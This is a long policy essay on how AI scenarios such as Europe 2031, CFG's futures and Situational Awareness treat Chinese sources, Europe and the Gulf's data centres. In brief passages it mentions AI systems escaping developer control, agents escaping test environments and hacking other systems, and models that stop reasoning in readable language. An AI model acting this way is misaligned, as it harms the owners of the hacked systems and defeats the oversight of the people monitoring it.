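
Translation used to be slow and expensive, which gave English-speaking scenario writers a good reason to ignore Chinese sources. Claude's bilingual version of the Five-Year Plan presents 62 chapters with the Chinese and English side by side. A writer who knows that a Chinese forecast exists can now get a usable English version in minutes.

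Small errors can still change the meaning. In its section on computing, the plan tells officials to 论证 the construction of very large AI computing clusters. Here the verb means to assess whether something is worth doing, and Euclera translates it as "feasibility studies". The AI translation reads "conduct demonstration and construction". A reader looking for signs that Beijing is concentrating its compute for a race to AGI could mistake a study for a decision to build.

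Translation can also lose cautious wording. ChinAI's 2024 *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* translates an essay by a professional translator who tested the English phrase "limited evidence". Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese that implied there was real evidence with some limits, but the phrase meant there was too little evidence to support a conclusion. Newer models may well get this right, but the mistake is serious in forecasts, where much of the meaning depends on words like "may" and "could".

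A translation only helps readers who can find it. When the Chinese Communist Party published its proposals for the Five-Year Plan in October 2025, the authorities also released official English versions. According to Pekingnology's *In English* (2025), many people still struggled to find them, so the newsletter posted the links. AI search tools can help, and the LessWrong post on AI 2027 used one to look for further Chinese coverage. But a writer who assumes that only Americans write AI scenarios is unlikely to search for foreign ones.

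Readers also need to know who is speaking and to whom. CSET's translation of the Zhu interview begins by explaining that the interview's publisher belongs to a state news agency aimed at overseas Chinese and foreigners with connections to China. Zhu argues in the interview that competition over AI is partly a struggle to control the narrative, and that American talk of insurmountable barriers in data and chips discourages other countries. A reader who knows the intended audience might treat the interview partly as an attempt to change that narrative. A machine translation of the article alone would not include this background unless the reader asked for it.

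Mistakes about context can be expensive. Wagner and colleagues describe a sharp fall in Baidu's share price caused by a newspaper report that a Chinese academic paper had linked the company's AI to military use. A newsletter put the loss at 36 billion Hong Kong dollars and argued that the newspaper had misread the paper. Wagner and colleagues think the newsletter had a point, despite its close ties to the Chinese party-state, because the researchers had probably asked language models for advice on military situations rather than building them into weapons. Even with the whole paper in English, investors might still have needed somebody they trusted to tell them which of these it described.

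## Europe as regulator, bystander or contender

The two best-known European scenarios of advanced AI are available in English, so a lack of translation cannot explain Europe's small part in AI 2027. Together they give Europe three possible roles. A regulator uses access to its market to make foreign developers follow its rules. A contender builds leading models, or owns so much of the industry that the leaders need its consent. A bystander adapts to whatever Washington and Beijing decide. In *Running the Wrong Race*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, Orlowski writes that the European Union sees itself as a regulator, weaker in technology than the United States or China but able to shape events through rules, standards and the size of its common market.

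CFG's *The future of AI* (July 2025), also known as *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, puts Europe in all three roles. *Europe 2031*, published eleven months later by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, describes how Europe could become a bystander. Daan Juijn co-wrote both works, so they are not independent judgements, and some of the difference between them probably reflects events in between.

### Ten endings from Brussels

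CFG arranged its five scenarios, each with two endings, by two variables. One is whether AI soon takes over enough AI research to produce autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The other is whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

| Scenario | What happens to AI | What Europe does |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows for lack of good training data | Nearly catches up, using open models |
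| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents | Defies them, successfully in only one ending |
| Diplomacy | An AI escapes its developer's control and governments cooperate | Pledges compute for safety research; in one ending, signs a global treaty |
| Arms race | The United States and China run secret national projects | Protests, then backs down |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Depends on the capacity it has already built |

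Europe comes closest to being a contender when AI improves slowly. In CFG's Plateau scenario, investors lose interest in giant data centres, and one EU country's leading company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025. Events have not followed that timeline. CFG described an investment drought by late 2026, but Juijn and colleagues report that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. Models have also kept improving quickly. A plateau could still come later, but Europe would then have a larger gap to close.

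The two endings of Big AI suggest that a regulator needs both legal powers and an alternative supplier that customers can turn to. The Commission has much the same legal powers in both endings. In both, the United States restricts powerful open-weight models in early 2027, and American companies threaten to leave Europe. In one ending, a European company called NimbusAI has just trained a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. Brussels resists the pressure, one large American company leaves, and four stay. In the other, the American restriction also covers cloud providers abroad, and Europe has no comparable model. Two companies suspend their services, and the other three hint that they might follow. The Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks Europe is struggling to maintain essential digital services.

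In *Arms race*, the United States stops European firms from selling chip-making tools and spare parts to China, without warning the EU. The Commission president responds by hinting publicly at the secret American project. The United States then threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements. When China later proposes a pause in military AI, Britain and India lead the diplomacy. In *Diplomacy*, Britain also does much of the early coordinating, through its AI Security Institute. The United States sees little value in sharing intelligence with the EU, whose AI companies lag behind.

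CFG later used these scenarios to choose policies in *AI Preparedness*, which began with more than 40 proposals and kept 20 that its evaluators expected to work well in all five futures. They include faster permits for data centres, a shared laboratory able to train frontier-scale models, and technology for verifying agreements between rivals. Verification technology could be useful even if Europe never builds a leading model. CFG warns that in Takeoff, Europe could not build such capacity quickly enough once AI had begun to improve itself.

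### From low compute to rationed AI

*Europe 2031* follows a single path. Its main characters are Caroline Dubois, a trade official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt, a German company founder in San Francisco. Apart from these two, everything up to June 2026 is meant to be real, and the speculation begins that August. Europe starts with 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States with 80%.

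France and Germany respond in September 2026 with popular measures that add little compute. They put €2 billion into a research institute and endorse a rule that critical public services must run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. In 2027 a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model that is very good at hacking. The ransomware attacks that follow do the most damage to the public bodies that have already switched to European suppliers, whose defences are weaker. Washington and Beijing then restrict open-weight models. The attacks ease, but Europe has lost its main alternative to closed American models.

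The next year, Washington tells the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling and servicing older lithography machines in China. The Dutch refuse and ask Japan and South Korea for help, but both depend on American military protection and neither helps. After Washington threatens ASML with penalties under American export law, the Dutch give way and get nothing in return.

In the story, compute is so scarce by April 2029 that the United States rations it by country. Close allies have unrestricted commercial access under the new Frontier Inference Services Rule, while China, Russia and Iran have none. About 100 countries, including most of Europe, are in a middle group called Tier 2, which together may use no more than 25% of any American provider's frontier inference. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) pointed out that the United States actually restricted foreign users in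 June 2026, within days of the story's publication and almost three years before the restrictions it describes.

### A quarter shared by 100 countries

Before the rule, European customers alone use nearly a quarter of American frontier inference. Juijn and colleagues write that sharing the 25% fairly with the other 80 or so countries would roughly halve Europe's supply, but the size of the cut depends on what "fairly" means and how much those countries were using.

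Suppose Europe used 24% and every Tier 2 customer takes the same percentage cut. If the other Tier 2 countries used *x*% between them, Europe's new share is:

25 × 24 / (24 + *x*)

| Other Tier 2 countries' earlier share | Europe's new share | Cut in Europe's share |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 17% |
| 12% | 16.7% | 31% |
| 24% | 12.5% | 48% |

Europe therefore loses half its share only if the other countries had already been using about as much frontier AI as Europe, or if somebody decides to give them more than they used before. Dividing access by population would be far worse for Europe, because India alone has about three times as many people as the EU. In each case, the size of Europe's loss, which is the most important number in the plot, depends on countries that have no part in it. If they were already such large customers, they should have had some influence on American companies.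 If somebody raised their quota, the story leaves out who did so and why.

The cut would also matter less over time if total supply kept growing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031. If supply grew 1.5 times a year, half of the old share would provide as much compute in less than two years as the full share did before the cut. European companies would still be worse off than American competitors whose supply had grown without a cut.

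### The retaliation vote

The Commission takes four months to decide that the rule amounts to economic coercion. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for retaliating against foreign pressure, would then let it tax American cloud services, but that would make scarce AI even more expensive for European companies. The Commission instead proposes to suspend American developers' intellectual property rights in Europe and to screen or block American takeovers. The most damaging option is to stop ASML from supplying and servicing chip factories in Arizona.

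In the scenario, an EU vote to retaliate falls short of a qualified majority, a failure crucial to the plot, but the countries named as opposing or abstaining are too few to block the measure. The Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against, and Italy abstains, which in practice counts as a vote against. These seven countries have about 28% of the EU's population. A qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, so the other 20 could have passed the measure. Spain's abstention would have been enough to defeat it, and perhaps the scenario leaves some opposing or abstaining governments unnamed.

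The tiers explain the split better than the story does. The Netherlands is in Tier 1, so its companies keep full access, which they could lose if the EU retaliates.

### Takeovers and an ultimatum

In 2030 Atlas, the leading American AI company, is worth $13 trillion and wants factories to build robots. It offers to buy Germany's largest carmaker, which is worth €18 billion and close to bankruptcy. Berlin blocks the sale on national security grounds. Within 72 hours the White House imposes very high tariffs on European cars, and three weeks later the companies announce a "partnership" that Atlas controls. American buyers take over other manufacturers in the same way. Meanwhile, unemployment rises, tax revenue falls and southern European governments borrow from Chinese state funds.

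By March 2031 Washington fears that Europe is moving towards China and demands control of ASML. A joint Dutch-American company would own the firm, and the United States would have the deciding vote on what ASML makes, who may buy its products and who gets the technology. In return, the United States would invest in ASML and pay European citizens, perhaps €100 a year each at first. If the EU refuses, it will lose all access to American AI. China threatens to review exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch accept.

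Europe can sign with Washington and give up its last source of leverage. It can side with Beijing, which may rescue southern Europe's finances but would give China the machines it needs to catch up. Or it can refuse both and risk losing AI and manufacturing supplies at once. A counter-embargo would probably fail, because the United States has already stockpiled enough machines and expertise to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI.

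The story stops before the leaders decide, and an epilogue set in 2034 does not reveal their choice. Until then, Europe counts as mostly reactive under the coding rule used for the other scenarios. But giving China advanced lithography machines could change the race between the superpowers, so Europe's leaders end the story with more power over the outcome of that race than they ever have in AI 2027, although every way of using it would hurt them.

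### The regions outside *Europe 2031*

India, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America have no active role in *Europe 2031*. Venezuela and Iran appear as targets of American military action in early 2026, and Iran is later listed among the countries without access to American AI. Japan and South Korea decline to help the Dutch. Britain does well from direct deals with Washington but is seen only from Brussels.

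Given the project's own figures, these omissions are hard to justify by a lack of compute. *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute in 2031 at slightly over 5%, and the combined share of countries outside Europe, the United States and China at about 11%. It lists projects of at least a gigawatt (GW) in six of those countries: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These add up to almost 24 GW, more than the 21 GW it predicts for all of Europe. Some of the projects may never open, but that is also true in Europe, where AI World found that ten of the 101 known projects accounted for more than half the planned capacity.

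The rationing rule puts Europe in the same group as dozens of these countries. A story about Europe can reasonably keep to European characters, but nobody in Brussels thinks of retaliating with those countries. If India and Brazil have large data centres and the same grievance, partnering with them makes at least as much sense as partnering with Japan or South Korea, which have unrestricted access.

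*Europe 2031* has the same difficulty in its recommendations. It proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They would pool their strengths in chips, talent and energy to secure access to frontier AI or demand safer models, and could mediate between Washington and Beijing. In the scenario, five of these eight countries are in Tier 1. By 2029 those five would risk losing their privileges if they stood up for the other three, so the coalition would have to make binding commitments before Washington sorted its members into tiers. CFG's list of possible partners in *AI Preparedness* is similar but includes India.

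### 15% of the world's compute

The most expensive recommendation is to raise Europe's share of AI compute to 15% by 2031. Europe would set aside zones for data centres and, in the version Caroline describes, cut permit times from two years to three months. American companies would build many of the data centres, and in return Europe would get guarantees that the sites would stay under European jurisdiction and that it would keep its access to frontier models. Caroline argues that Washington would not cut Europe off if doing so put that much compute at risk.

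Frederike Kaltheuner, who writes on technology policy, calculated that reaching the target of 15 per cent of the 370 GW expected worldwide would require about 55 GW, compared with roughly 2 GW in Europe today. Running continuously, this capacity would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024, though actual use would be lower because data centres do not always run at full power. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will reach 21 GW without a change of policy. The recommendation would add about 34 GW to that, using up to 300 terawatt-hours a year, which is still a very large increase to supply within five years.

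Kaltheuner also points out that a chip installed in Europe is unavailable to other regions. *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's gain would come mainly from the American share, which would fall by about nine percentage points, and slightly from countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Members of the proposed coalition would compete for the same chips. To attract American companies away from places with cheaper power and quicker permits, Europe would probably have to offer tax breaks or looser environmental rules.

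Critics doubt above all that data centres owned by American companies would make Europe less dependent on the United States. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun writes that American cloud companies already control about 70% of Europe's computing infrastructure, and argues that they will obey Washington before Brussels wherever their buildings are. Kaltheuner uses the plot of *Europe 2031* against its recommendations, arguing that if Washington can halve Europe's supply by executive decision in 2029, it could also ignore a guarantee it signed in 2026.

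In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), Juijn agrees that European ownership would be better but calls it unrealistic for now. He says Europe should try to build its own cloud industry but needs an interim solution. This explains why he accepts American owners, but not how Europe would enforce the guarantees. A European government could cut the power to an American data centre, which would hurt the United States while compute was scarce. That threat might deter Washington from breaking an agreement, but carrying it out would neither restore Europe's access nor make the company keep supplying new models.

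The other recommendations are meant to help Europe earn money from AI. Companies could dismiss workers more easily, while the state paid for generous unemployment support and retraining, as in Denmark. Europe would also invest in robotics and industrial AI, and its leaders would offer voters a positive picture of life with AI. Kaltheuner notes that American cloud companies are already active in robotics, and that European robot makers might have to run their software on competitors' computers.

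### How much the frontier is worth

The case for spending so much depends on how badly Europe needs the best models. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron says he thinks most companies and governments would do well enough with cheaper ones, just as Paris is better served by buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars than by a Ferrari. He wants Europe to stop chasing the frontier, put useful AI to work across its economy and share the benefits widely, along with other middle powers. Open-weight models are central to this plan.

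Kaltheuner, citing Epoch AI, writes that frontier models' lead over other models has shrunk from one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. If that continues, European companies could use open-weight models with only a small loss in performance. In her view, Juijn and colleagues' story would end differently if Washington and Beijing didn't ban such models. She doubts that China would ban them, because they are one of its best ways of competing with American companies.

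That argument is strongest for tasks where the result's quality doesn't depend on what anyone else is using. A model that translates a hospital's letters well will still do so after a better one appears. Cyber defence is different because a hospital needs protection against the best model its attackers can get. Even a few months' delay could be dangerous there, which is why the ransomware episode is more convincing than the story's broader claim that Europe's economy would collapse. A European government could pay for frontier models in security and use open ones elsewhere, so it might need far less than 15% of the world's compute.

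Kaltheuner objects more broadly that the story details what happens if Europe does too little, but not what happens if it builds the data centres and the predictions prove wrong. The story assumes that AI will spread quickly through the economy, that the frontier's lead will last, that developers will make large profits, that users will gain too, and that Europe can succeed in robotics, and she argues that all of these assumptions have to hold. Von Thun opens his reply with a rival story in which the AI bubble has burst and publicly subsidised data centres stand idle.

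The explainer published with *Europe 2031* (2026) calls the plot plausible enough to take very seriously, but not a prediction. It says the story focuses on sovereignty because Europe needs power of its own before it can do anything about AI's other risks. That is a fair reason for choosing one subject, but a policy on this scale needs testing against more than one future. CFG did this, and its evaluators still rated special zones for data centres as very urgent. CFG expects the zones to attract private investment without much public spending, so taxpayers would lose less if demand fell short.

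In reply to a critical post by Sarah on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter pmanen disputes the idea that Europe is weak because it stands between two blocs. Pmanen argues that Europe gets on better with Washington and Beijing than they do with each other, and has a large, wealthy market that AI companies want. In a race, only the distance to the leader counts, so a story framed as a race will undervalue markets, skills and factories. Pmanen sees a symptom of this in the treatment of ASML, which brings Europe mainly trouble in the story even though both superpowers depend on the company.

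Non-alignment works for Europe when each power would rather keep it neutral than push it towards the other. That is roughly the situation in 2028, when Washington wants a Dutch export ban and Beijing wants the trade to continue. The Dutch could have asked Washington for guaranteed AI access in return for a ban. By 2031 both powers think AI could decide which of them prevails, and each would rather threaten Europe than leave ASML available to the other. If pmanen is right that AI will produce several strong players and no final winner, the two powers may never reach that point, and Europe could go on bargaining for years.

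### The AI Act when compute is scarce

The EU regulates AI mainly through the AI Act, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models and restrict their access to the market. It can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

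The first large test may come soon. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December 2026, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In *Europe 2031*, the EU's AI Office is so occupied with proceedings against two American developers in 2028 that it takes no action when new models stop reasoning in language that people can read. The planned investigations, by contrast, would directly concern a safety failure.

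They would also test how far European authority extends. Like OpenBrain's internal models in AI 2027, agents in a test environment may be out of the EU's reach. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If the Commission can show that the Act applies, European regulators would gain influence over what happens inside a laboratory before release; otherwise, they would have to wait until a company offers a model for sale.

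Even a clear legal victory would depend on companies wanting to stay in Europe. Juijn told Science|Business that the Act relies on this, and that American providers will have little reason to serve Europe if compute becomes very scarce. Von Thun disagrees, citing an estimate that AI developers limited to the American market would need to earn $2,400 a month from each of 70 million office workers, or about $2 trillion a year. He thinks they could not earn that much, so the threat of losing the European market should give Brussels considerable power.

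A simple example shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a unit of compute costs a developer $4 to run and earns $10 from European customers. If the developer has spare chips, leaving Europe would lose it $6 of profit per unit, so it should accept European rules that cost up to that much. If all its chips are in use and customers elsewhere would pay $9 for the same unit, leaving would cost it only $1. The EU therefore has a sixth of the leverage in the second case, even though the European market is the same size in both.

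Brussels could still enforce some rules under scarcity. A developer can spread the cost of a safety report or an inspection over all its European sales, which may bring it well below $1 per unit. Brussels would have more trouble enforcing demands that hold back a whole model, such as a long delay or expensive retraining. Developers may also accept lower profits for a few years to avoid losing European customers permanently. For this reason, developers in *Europe 2031* privately ask Washington to soften the rationing rule, although they are unwilling to object in public.

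Hosting data centres gives Europe a different kind of leverage from controlling access to its market. An American company can replace a European site fairly easily when chips are plentiful, but not when they are scarce, so a shortage makes hosting compute more useful to Europe while market access becomes less useful. This is a better argument for the recommendation to build than the promise of guaranteed access, and it doesn't require Europe to reach exactly 15%. But Europe would need to have the data centres before the shortage, and closing one would still hurt the local users who relied on it.

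## The Gulf states as owners of computing power and capital

Europe has yet to build the data centres that would give it this leverage. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have made hosting them a national strategy, hoping to become what one Saudi-based executive called the "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China. They have cheap energy, plenty of money and governments that can start huge projects quickly. The two countries are also a good test of the best-known scenarios, which appeared shortly before most of the Gulf's large AI projects.

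### A bystander in one text and a danger in the other

In AI 2027, the Middle East only reacts to events. In May 2025, a month after the scenario was published, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had written that developers short of electricity might build their largest data centres in the Middle East, where rulers were offering power and sites to get "a seat at the AGI-table". He saw three dangers. People with physical access to the machines could more easily steal a model's parameters, perhaps for China. A host government could seize the data centres and build AGI itself once the race became close. Even if it never did so, the possibility would give it influence over the United States. He compared this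 to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. He wanted the United States to burn more natural gas and loosen its permitting rules so that the data centres could be built at home.

This passage gives Gulf governments more power than AI 2027 does, since a ruler who seized the right datacenter might gain superintelligence. But in the passage they can only make things worse. Aschenbrenner mentions their money as a temptation that Americans should resist, and does not consider what these governments might want from AI besides power over others.

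He also repeated a rumour that someone was building a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait. Two years later, the leading site is in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti AI ventures have struggled at home, while the country's sovereign wealth fund invests heavily in data infrastructure abroad.

### From gigawatts to working chips

Gulf announcements usually give a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of electricity, while export licences specify a number of chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives both figures for a planned expansion by Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The expansion's chips, about 27,000 in total, would need up to 84 MW, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each.

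G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the Abu Dhabi campus. The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster linked to OpenAI's Stargate venture in the United States. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the first two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, were complete, and that the developer would soon deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the Abu Dhabi buildings were only then entering commissioning, the testing before normal use. They account for 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

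Chips took longer to arrive than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, which Just Security describes as enough for a 100 MW data centre in each country. By Humain's ratio of chips to megawatts, that estimate is right only if each company could buy 35,000. G42 had asked for 100,000 a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of undisclosed size.

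Humain's plans are even larger than G42's, but less of its capacity is close to opening. *Al-Eqtisadiah*, a Saudi business newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the company was planning more than 6 GW and described the work as on schedule. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported an early contract for a campus of that size. Builders have started on the first 100 MW of a 1.5 GW site at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Eastmoney's *沙特主权财富基金PIF旗下Humain启动百兆瓦级数据中心建设* (2026) cited a statement that those 100 MW should open in 2028. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that another 100 MW in Riyadh was still out to tender in October.

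| Stage | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Over 6 GW planned by Humain |
| Licensed in November 2025 | 35,000 chips, about 100 MW | 35,000 chips, about 100 MW |
| Under construction | Ajman, 100 MW, close to delivery | Oxagon, 100 MW, due in 2028 |
| Built but not yet in normal use | 200 MW in Abu Dhabi | None of the sites named above |
| Running | None of the Abu Dhabi campus | Some Blackwell chips, number undisclosed |

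The table leaves out other companies' projects. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* lists a 500 MW data centre that Elon Musk's xAI announced in Saudi Arabia and $15.2 billion of Microsoft investment in the UAE. It says that all the Gulf projects on its list were still under construction in spring 2026.

Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for about 25 MW of chips and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. At the same price per megawatt, chips for 6 GW would cost about $70 billion. Humain was initially trying to raise $2.5 billion from investors, so a scenario writer should not count on all 6 GW yet.

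### Who could switch off Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is on Emirati territory, near an air base that hosts American troops. Khazna, a G42 company, constructed the buildings. It is less clear who owns the chips, but American export rules limit who could own them.

The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), still requires licences for advanced chips in the UAE. It exempts Emirati government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight named American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Emirati state-owned companies do not qualify automatically, but the Commerce Department promises to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company.

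The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply for approval again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. Chips that G42 had bought for Abu Dhabi would then pass from Emirati to American ownership while staying in the same place.

Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in the project, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. Chinese companies might also want to rent capacity, and Just Security warned in July that the new exemption had removed the licence conditions limiting their remote access.

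The November rule on remote access closes much of that gap. The July exemption explicitly does not override the part of the export regulations that contains this rule, so the rule should apply to G42 as well. Morrison Foerster explain that data centres already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington can thus put pressure on the owner of installed chips by threatening to block future exports.

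Several governments could stop the campus in different ways:

| Government | What it could do | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Cut the power | Nothing, once backup power ran out |
| UAE | Seize the site | Whatever it could operate without American help |
| United States | Refuse to send more chips | The installed chips, for as long as they lasted |
| United States | Order American companies to stop serving the site | Open-weight models, if an Emirati owner controlled the chips |
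| Iran | Attack the buildings | Sites elsewhere |

An order to American companies would probably take effect fastest, since Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours. If OpenAI received a similar order, Stargate UAE could lose its best models even if all its chips still worked. If the chips had an Emirati owner, that owner could switch to open-weight models, though choosing Chinese ones might break the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China. If OpenAI or Oracle owned the chips, the UAE would have to seize them before it could switch. Aschenbrenner feared that a Gulf ruler would seize chips to win the AGI race, but a ruler might also do so to keep hospitals and ministries running after Washington had cut them off.

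### Iranian missiles and building schedules

Iran turned out to be the more immediate danger. After American and Israeli air strikes began a war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

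Aschenbrenner's three dangers all came from the host government, but when Iran targeted data centres, the host was a victim too. The attacks on data centres in *Superintelligence Strategy* are meant to stop a rival's superintelligence project. Iran was trying to pressure Washington to end a war, and nobody was close to superintelligence at the time.

Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis had already warned in the *Washington Post* that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical AI data centres. A scenario writer in early 2025 could have included a drone attack on Gulf data centres without predicting the Iran war itself.

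The richest Gulf states have kept building data centres despite the war, according to *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in the *Washington Post*. Abu Dhabi broke ground in May 2025 and had its first two buildings 19 months later. Before the war, according to Just Security, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data centre, and the United States took two years. If commissioning goes quickly, the first 200 MW may therefore open at close to the pre-war pace.

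Later phases are more exposed. Just Security's economic model assumes a six-month delay, which would turn the UAE's two-month advantage over the United States into a four-month disadvantage. It also adds 10% to construction costs other than computing equipment, and includes annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, or $150 million on a $30 billion project. Under these assumptions, building in the UAE is likely to earn less than building in the United States.

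Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. The first phase would continue with extra protection, but the rest of the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground or inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision.

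Spreading compute over many sites could also change what the Gulf uses it for. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a key uncertainty was whether developers could split one training run across many sites. If that remains difficult, a scattered network will be better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. Electricity is also a limit, although Aschenbrenner described the region as offering "boundless power". Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus, at full size, could use up to a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

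### Licences in return for investment

The terms of the Gulf's deals with the United States give some reason to see it as an extension of American power. In 2025 the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for chips and other technology. The US Commerce Department reportedly approved the November shipments only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that Washington wants to sell other countries complete packages of hardware, models and software that would keep them dependent.

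Some of the Gulf's new compute will also serve Americans. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW to be hosted in Saudi Arabia, about 60%, are for an unnamed US customer.

The Toda Peace Institute likewise describes Gulf rulers as accepting dependence in return for protection and privileged treatment. It lists the pledges they made during President Trump's 2025 visit, including $600 billion from Saudi Arabia and $200 billion from the UAE as the first stage of $1.4 trillion over ten years. These totals include weapons, aircraft and much else, so they are a poor guide to how much the Gulf will invest in AI.

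Still, American companies need some of that money. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that AI data centres have become too expensive for even the largest cloud companies to finance alone, while smaller companies that rent out chips pay high interest. Gulf investors can lend and build more cheaply than either. They are also investing outside the United States. MGX has invested in a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers.

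The July 2026 rule is the best evidence that the UAE has bargaining strength. It moved the country into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments or concessions on China or Russia in return, and concluded that Washington had given the UAE everything it asked for, at least on paper. That slightly overstates the outcome, since most Emirati companies still need licences and G42's exemption has an end date. The change is still large, because in 2024 the United States was restricting chip sales to the whole region.

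Investment may not be the main reason for the UAE's favourable treatment. The rule includes praise for the country's help during the American campaign against Iran, while critics point to Emirati business ties with President Trump's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, who is Trump's Middle East envoy. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX used the same company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The sequence does not prove that these deals influenced the licences, but if they did, the UAE's influence might not outlast this administration.

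Under the coding rule used for the scenarios, the Gulf mainly supplies land, energy and money. The UAE may also count as acting, because its choices seem to have helped change American export policy. How long that influence lasts depends partly on which side can more easily replace the other. American companies could probably find other investors, at a higher price, more easily than the UAE could find another supplier of frontier chips. The UAE also weakened its bargaining position by agreeing to cut AI ties with China, since it can no longer easily threaten to buy there. American courts and sanctions can reach money already invested in American data centres, just as the Emirati police can reach American machines in Abu Dhabi.

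### Saudi plans to 2030 and the comparison with India

The Saudi government treats AI mainly as a way to build an economy that can outlast oil. Two-thirds of the measures in Agenda 2030, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's national programme, need AI, according to *Pivotal Powers 2024*, a report from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank (de Hoop Scheffer, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2024). A separate data and AI strategy, launched in 2020, aims to make the kingdom a global leader in both. In 2024 the government expected data centre investment to reach $15 billion by 2030. The chips alone for Humain's 6 GW would cost several times that, so the plans have grown far more than the time available to carry them out.

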